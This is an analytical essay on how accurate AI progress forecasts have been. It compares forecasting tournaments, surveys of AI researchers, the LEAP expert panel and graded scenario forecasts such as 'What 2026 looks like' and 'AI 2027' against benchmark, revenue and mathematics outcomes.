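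Most of the participants' longer-range AI forecasts have not yet resolved. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts gave 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates widened by 35%.

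Small changes in the question changed these long-range answers a lot. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that transforms the world as much, they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070.

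The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some teams argued for shorter timelines because AI had been progressing faster than forecast, but others replied that this argument relied too much on the recent past.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had come through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers do.

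| Question | Value when the survey opened | Value after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
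| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of human experts.

The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, and the respondents were about as confident as they should have been. Their 80% ranges contained the benchmark results 81% of the time on average, although fewer than half gave ranges. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.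 A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible.

Forecasts about the wider world were worse. Respondents underestimated revenue nearly twofold and overestimated public concern about technology threefold. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

### What the o3 announcement was worth

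OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, so some people answered before the news and others after it. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The news therefore cut the error by about two-thirds. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because the two errors cancelled out.

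The announcement was so informative because much of the coming year's progress had already happened. On the log-odds scale, o3 accounted for about 60% of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores between the survey's opening and the end of 2025. For FrontierMath the share was about 70%, using the 18.7% score Epoch AI measured for o3. OpenAI's staff saw o3's results before the public did, so they already had most of the answer to a question about the following year's scores on these two benchmarks, while outsiders had to wait for the announcement.

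But the 24% that OpenAI announced came from its own test, while the outcome depended on Epoch AI's, which tended to give lower scores. Some forecasters also expected the jump to continue. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters in early 2025 was 65.7%, and even the lower quartile of 52% was well above the outcome. Later, with 22 forecasters, the Metaculus estimate was 42.4%.

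Epoch AI's writer had made the same mistake, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%. He attributes this to overreacting to o3 and trusting the benchmark's difficulty labels too much. About three quarters of the problems are rated at undergraduate or graduate level, so a score near 75% seemed reasonable to him, but the labels poorly predicted which problems AI could solve.

Outdated data affected the revenue forecast more. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by a factor of 4.8. Epoch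 AI attributes more of the miss to growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The superforecasters qualified through geopolitical forecasting, most by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

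Panelists receive new questions roughly every month. For most quantities they give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three rounds the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The panel is due to run for three years. Sarma and colleagues think its main advantage over one-off surveys is that it can follow the same people, which may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and show who updates well.

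The experts disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter put it below 30%.

Forecasters gave similar answers whether they were computer scientists, economists, policy specialists or people in industry, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. But most people in industry don't see a frontier company's unreleased models, so this comparison provides little evidence about the value of inside information.

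Some of the panel's forecasts have already resolved. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several of them with outcomes. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to AGI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025, so his forecasts can be compared too.

| Measure | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
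| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours at end of 2026 | 6 hours at end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in spring 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | About 4% at end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
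| Annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $225 billion for frontier companies at end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than three years early. Only 23% of them had expected even 90% by then.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, were proved wrong fastest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. Soon after it closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had solved only five of 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem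 each, and that together they had solved three different problems. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so a small improvement could change the score considerably. The small number of problems excuses some of the forecasters' error, but it was also a reason for them to give wide ranges.

AI reached the panel's forecast for the 80% time horizon while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and on May 8 METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The gain the panel had expected over eight months was therefore public less than three weeks after the survey opened. Todd thinks his own forecast of six hours is on track, but the best models were still at about three hours in September.

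The panel's forecast of AI use at work started from a figure that was too low. The organisers told panelists that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Most panelists expected about 4% at the end of 2025, double the figure they were shown. If the 5.7% outcome is comparable with the 4.1% estimate, AI use grew by about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast of the level was too low.

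Todd's comparison probably overstates how often forecasters were too cautious. He made it in October 2026, when forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own revenue forecast may still turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But some of the misses, especially on FrontierMath, are too large for the timing to explain.

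The Forecasting Research Institute has published comparisons for individual questions, but apparently no scored report on the panel's accuracy as of December 2026. Such scores can depend on a question's exact wording. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

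### How the panel changed its mind about AGI

In the spring of 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

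These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by their conditional 50% for 2050 gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. The same calculation for 2065, their conditional 75% date, gives 60%, so their unconditional median would be between 2050 and 2065. This is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people, but the headline date is clearly earlier than the panel's overall forecast.

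The institute could measure how panelists' forecasts of AI's impact changed. In 2025, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average had hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74% of panelists had changed their rating by no more than one point.

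That is a modest change after a year in which AI exceeded many of the panel's forecasts. It may be reasonable, because someone can be surprised by a benchmark result without expecting it to matter much to society. But the experts' record on benchmarks gives little support to their longer timelines.

The panel's answers are easy to misread, as an earlier question about AI's future shows. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the survey had asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030. Someone who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" might consider it almost certain that most will choose something else. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

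### Why Todd's forecasts were too slow

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but still underestimated its benchmark scores. He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. Cotra made a similar compromise between the two trends in her forecast for 2026.

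His other mistake was to think of benchmark gains in percentage points rather than log odds. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

Even on the right scale, a forecast would have depended on where the trend started. At the end of 2025, extrapolating FrontierMath scores in log odds to September 2026 would have given about 60% if the trend started just after the o3 announcement, at 18.7%. Starting at the 2% of November 2024 would have given about 87%, much closer to the actual 94%. A forecaster using the later start would have treated o3 as a one-off jump, while one using the earlier start would have treated such jumps as part of the trend. The second assumption was right for FrontierMath, but the Metaculus forecasters who expected the o3 jump to continue through 2025 had been wrong.

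Todd's largest miss was in mathematical research, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seemed to have solved one by October 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He hadn't expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark so soon, and he thought there might be a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and finding something new.

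### Why the AI Digest respondents did better

The AI Digest respondents forecast about a year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament forecast up to three years ahead, from before the release of ChatGPT. By the theory of random walks, that difference alone should make the tournament's errors much larger. It doesn't explain the panel's errors, because the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% time horizon covered a year or less, and AI overtook or matched both within weeks.

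Newer information can't be the whole explanation either. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% at the end of 2025. About eight months after that survey, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, even though he had newer data and AI would have an extra year to improve. Most of the panel was more pessimistic than he was.

The respondents' interest in AI probably helped their accuracy. They had chosen to follow a newsletter on AI progress, and many worked in the field. They also expected fast progress, which is an advantage in a year when progress is fast, even if the reasons for expecting it are poor. But if optimism had been the main cause of their accuracy, the most optimistic respondents should have done best. Epoch AI found that those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than the others, though the difference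 was small enough to be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

The choice of questions also helped, because all five benchmarks had published scores that respondents could extrapolate. The same people did badly on revenue, where the data was poorer. They also did worse on Cybench, where some tried to guess companies' motives instead of following the scores. Their good overall result on the benchmarks owes something to luck, since there were only five, these were correlated, and OpenAI had just given respondents a large hint about two of them.

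### Whether superforecasters' skill carries over to AI

Hadshar warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, and results since then have been mixed. The strongest evidence against their accuracy on AI is that they gave the tournament's four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%. Todd also concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most.

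Yet the AI experts also underestimated progress. They gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and their average of 24.6% was still a poor forecast. The difference between the groups was smaller than the error they shared. On green technology, the superforecasters' greater caution made them more accurate. Their errors on AI seem to come more from a habit of expecting slow change than from a lack of skill. That habit is usually right for world events but has led to poor forecasts about AI.

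Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, published in 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates come mostly from the period since 2021, so adding a fixed correction for forecasters' caution assumes that the pattern since then will continue.

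Superforecasters have also changed their views more than the experts have. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. At the recent pace AI would reach that level in early 2027, closer to the superforecasters' date.

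Superforecasters' skill on general questions is well established. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions resolved so far in that comparison are mostly short-range and have plenty of data. People with strong records also did well in the AI Digest survey. Cotra came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, regularly a top forecaster, came 14th.

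None of these exercises has yet compared the accuracy of a large group of superforecasters with that of a large group of AI experts on the same AI questions. The panel can do this early in 2027, when its forecasts for the end of 2026 resolve.

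## Surveys of AI researchers

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for machines with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

Many predictors put AI about twenty years away, regardless of when they were writing. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attribute to experts, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attribute to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people expect AI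 to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

An error led Armstrong and Sotala (2012) to the conclusion their paper became known for, that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

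Armstrong's new analysis, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, sorted predictors by field. People working specifically on AGI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, but, as with company staff today, it is unclear from the data whether they knew more or had chosen the work because they were optimistic.

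The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years persisted after the correction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that, apart from the very oldest, early predictions are distributed much like later ones, which is weak evidence that predictors weren't learning much from events. But published predictions come only from people who choose to publish them, while a survey can at least put the same question to everyone in a defined group.

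### Four surveys of conference authors

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last survey in 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which was the largest, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the December 2024 survey had over 1,000. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions had stayed the same since 2016, so the answers can be compared over time.

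About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. People with strong views on AI's future may have been more willing to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve $F_i$ to respondent $i$'s three points, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years, and averages the curves of all $N$ respondents:

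$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's own median. The average also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In 2023 the average was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, which could mean that every respondent gave it a 10% chance, or that a tenth were certain of it and the rest ruled it out.

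AI researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. It moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved even more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

The researchers changed their minds much less about particular abilities. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. The 13-year shift in the distant date looks more like a change in respondents' general impression of AI. Nearer dates have less room to move, but they should have moved more than this if respondents had worked out the distant date from their expectations about particular tasks.

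### What the framing effects imply

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people who were asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while people who were asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. The reported date of 2047 comes from an equal mixture of the two groups' answers.

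The 17-year gap is larger than the revision between 2022 and 2023. The revision was still real, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question in each survey, and even the later answer of 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which form gives more accurate answers. Perhaps the fixed years act as a hint, since someone asked about the next 50 years may infer that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait.

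Respondents' forecasts are 69 years later when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time the economy needs to adopt the machines. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored it. Others may have become more cautious because they first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Part of the gap could also be because only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

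Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* called the result "a very large survey full of contradictions". Each respondent saw only one form of the question, so individuals needn't have contradicted themselves on that point. But the wording moved the average by decades, which shouldn't happen if most researchers had a considered date in mind. It seems more likely that many of them make up an answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

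AI researchers also disagree with one another more than they seem to realise. Individual forecasts in 2023 varied widely, and respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Yet when respondents were asked how much their views on its timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

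In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) advises against quoting a single median year from these surveys. His reanalysis combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is less useful to a planner than a single date, but it describes the researchers' answers much better.

### Nearer milestones and the mathematics results

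The 2023 survey covered 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced AI labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. The dates below are those by which the average forecast gave a task at least a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Task | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Early: AI completes software tasks that take people about a week |
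| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | By 2028 | Early: AI passed human experts on a set of machine learning research tasks in 2025 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Not yet due, hard to judge |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Not yet due, hard to judge |
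| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 | About 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | About 24 years early |

The earliest forecast date is 2028, so none of these milestones can be late or on time yet. The coding forecasts were only slightly too cautious, while the mathematics forecasts were wrong by about two decades.

The December 2024 survey did no better on mathematics. According to Todd, its median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. That is four years later than the 2023 median, although OpenAI announced o3's large jump on FrontierMath in the same month as the survey.

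In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000.

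The researchers expected to wait about 30 years, and the first of these results took 21 months. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would imply a probability of only

$$1 - 2^{-1.75/30} \approx 4\%$$

that it would come so soon. One of the few people who expected it was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

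Respondents seem to have judged difficulty by what people find hard. They expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove a publishable theorem. The occupations they most often named as among the last to be automated were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. Erdil's argument from evolution implies the opposite order.

Armstrong and Sotala had warned more generally in 2012 that people could hardly forecast progress that needs a new insight, though they thought people could forecast progress from steady work fairly well. Their main example was the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, and that anyone who does should use much wider error bars. A forecaster who followed this advice might still have chosen a median in the 2050s, but would have given the 2020s a substantial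 probability.

### Whether technical knowledge makes up for lack of practice

Critics of these surveys argue that AI researchers know how the systems work but have no practice at forecasting. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, writing that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents and that the framing effects count against the accuracy of the answers. Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expertise gives a reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI for 2047 won't find out for decades. Respondents also gain nothing by being accurate.

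Technical knowledge does seem to help, since AI experts have done better elsewhere than people with more forecasting practice. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the AI outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did, and Todd concludes that they also beat superforecasters and the public over the 18 months to October 2026.

That doesn't make the surveys reliable, though, because the tournament and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked experts to explain their reasoning, and the tournament also offered prizes. Conference authors answer many unrelated questions in one sitting, including some about four tasks drawn at random from the 39.

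The panel's forecasts for mathematics were much better than the survey's, though its median expert was still far too cautious. The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a figure of 30% for the panel's most sceptical quarter. Assuming a constant yearly chance, that implies a median date of about 2054, the same as in the December 2024 survey, so the typical conference author was about as pessimistic as the panel's sceptics. The panel and the survey differed partly because the panel's question was easier, since it counted substantial help, and partly because the panel made its forecasts later.

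Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This happens when people err in different directions and the errors cancel out. But on mathematics most respondents erred in the same direction, and a question's wording can shift a whole group's answers. Asking more people doesn't remove either kind of error. The margin of error around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

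The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of when human-level AI will arrive. They show how widely researchers' opinions vary and, because AI Impacts repeats the same questions, when those opinions change. The results can refute a claim that researchers agree on a date, or that they all think human-level AI is far off, but they can't show that 2047 is a better estimate than 2035 or 2060.

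## Detailed scenarios graded claim by claim

A scenario forecast is one connected story about the future, with dated events. Its author decides what to include, so a scenario can contain claims that no survey organiser would have thought to ask about. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He and his co-authors later wrote *AI 2027* in much the same way.

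A detailed scenario will almost certainly get at least one claim wrong. If it makes 20 claims, and each has an 80% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have, the chance that all 20 come true is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Graders therefore check each claim separately and count how many held. Even that can be harsh, because one wrong early guess may make several later claims that depend on it false.

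The author also can't just write down the most likely event at each step. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained why to Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A story made of the most likely steps would never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises.

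A scenario usually follows its author's most likely dates, which tend to be earlier than the author's medians, so reality should lag behind the story more often than not, even if the author's probabilities are perfect. An *AI 2027* author, replying to *My AI predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, so he saw about an 80% chance of slower progress and expected a pace multiplier below 1.

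### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong in 2021

Kokotajlo published his post in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. He was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and had not yet joined OpenAI. The post first appeared as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, but in it he wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge from his story quickly.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
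|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to repay training costs within a year or so | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about $5\times10^{25}$ operations | Grok-2 used about $3\times10^{25}$ |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
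| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | An AI called Cicero did in 2022, against people who didn't know what it was |
| 2025 | Companies focus on letting models work longer before answering | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| 2026 | The internet divides into ideological territories with their own software | Didn't happen |

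*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent check published on LessWrong, grades 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. It marks 19 as completely right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong. (The published totals for the last two categories are each one too low.) Seven of the nine claims for 2022 were completely right, compared with five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

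These verdicts are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Another grader could easily disagree. The LessWrong evaluation picks out the claim that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024 as especially impressive. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) counts the same claim as a miss because some companies did train bigger models that year. Kokotajlo, whom Collier was interviewing, agreed.

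The technical claims seemed to the LessWrong grader to have done better than the claims about society, and Kokotajlo's own review mostly supports this. He foresaw that chatbots would be followed by models that write "notes to self", now called chain of thought, before they answer, and then by groups of AI agents that call on one another and check each other's work. He told Collier that he was somewhat lucky to get the years right.

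His worst misses were political and cultural. He expected AI propaganda to surge by 2024 and people to retreat into separate internets, including one built by Mormons. He now says he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about AI changing people's political opinions, though he notes that bot farm operators don't publish their data.

The division between technical and political claims has exceptions. Kokotajlo's prediction of the chip war was geopolitical, and he got everything right except the date. He was wrong on a technical matter, predicting that companies would build agents by training language models on games and that people would play video games with their AI assistants. Companies trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He says he should have done some rough arithmetic first, because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft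 wouldn't bring in much more revenue.

### The public knowledge behind the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo used no inside information. He predicted the technology by starting from what GPT-3 could already do and asking what the obvious next use would be. He got his numbers by extrapolating the growth in model size and borrowing from Cotra's biological anchors report, assuming that costs and algorithms would improve about 50% faster in the near term than she expected.

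He still underestimated algorithmic progress. *What 2026 looks like* has better methods reducing the computation needed to train a giant model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or halving it every 18 months. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated a halving time of eight months, which would have made the reduction about 180-fold. This is a milder version of the mistake that ruined Cotra's date, and it mattered far less in a story that ended after five years. Its main effect was probably that the AI systems in the story were somewhat less capable than the real ones, which the LessWrong grader also noticed.

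Kokotajlo extrapolated politics in much the same way as computing power, but the political trend reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to be using moderation to influence public debate. He assumed they would continue, with AI making them better at it, until their opponents built their own platforms. Instead, this kind of moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched to supporting Donald Trump.

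### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* took far more work. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and speed up its research in 2026. In 2027 they take over coding and then research, and within about a year they are superintelligent. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

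In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the claims about 2025. They calculated a pace multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions, combined these within categories, and then averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and they summarised it as roughly 65%. The table shows some of the components. A few of the figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's later replies to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts.

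| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2, from the gain in points |
| 80% time horizon | Path leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
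| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Higher than the authors now think it was | The authors' own estimate | 0.17 |
| Computing power (seven predictions) | | Mostly on pace | Not far from 1 |

The time-horizon grade depends on which forecast one uses. The first published chart contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace forecast by the line on that chart.

The plain average of all 15 predictions is higher, at 75%, and their median is 84%, but the seven predictions about computing power raise both figures considerably. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, which the computing predictions don't test.

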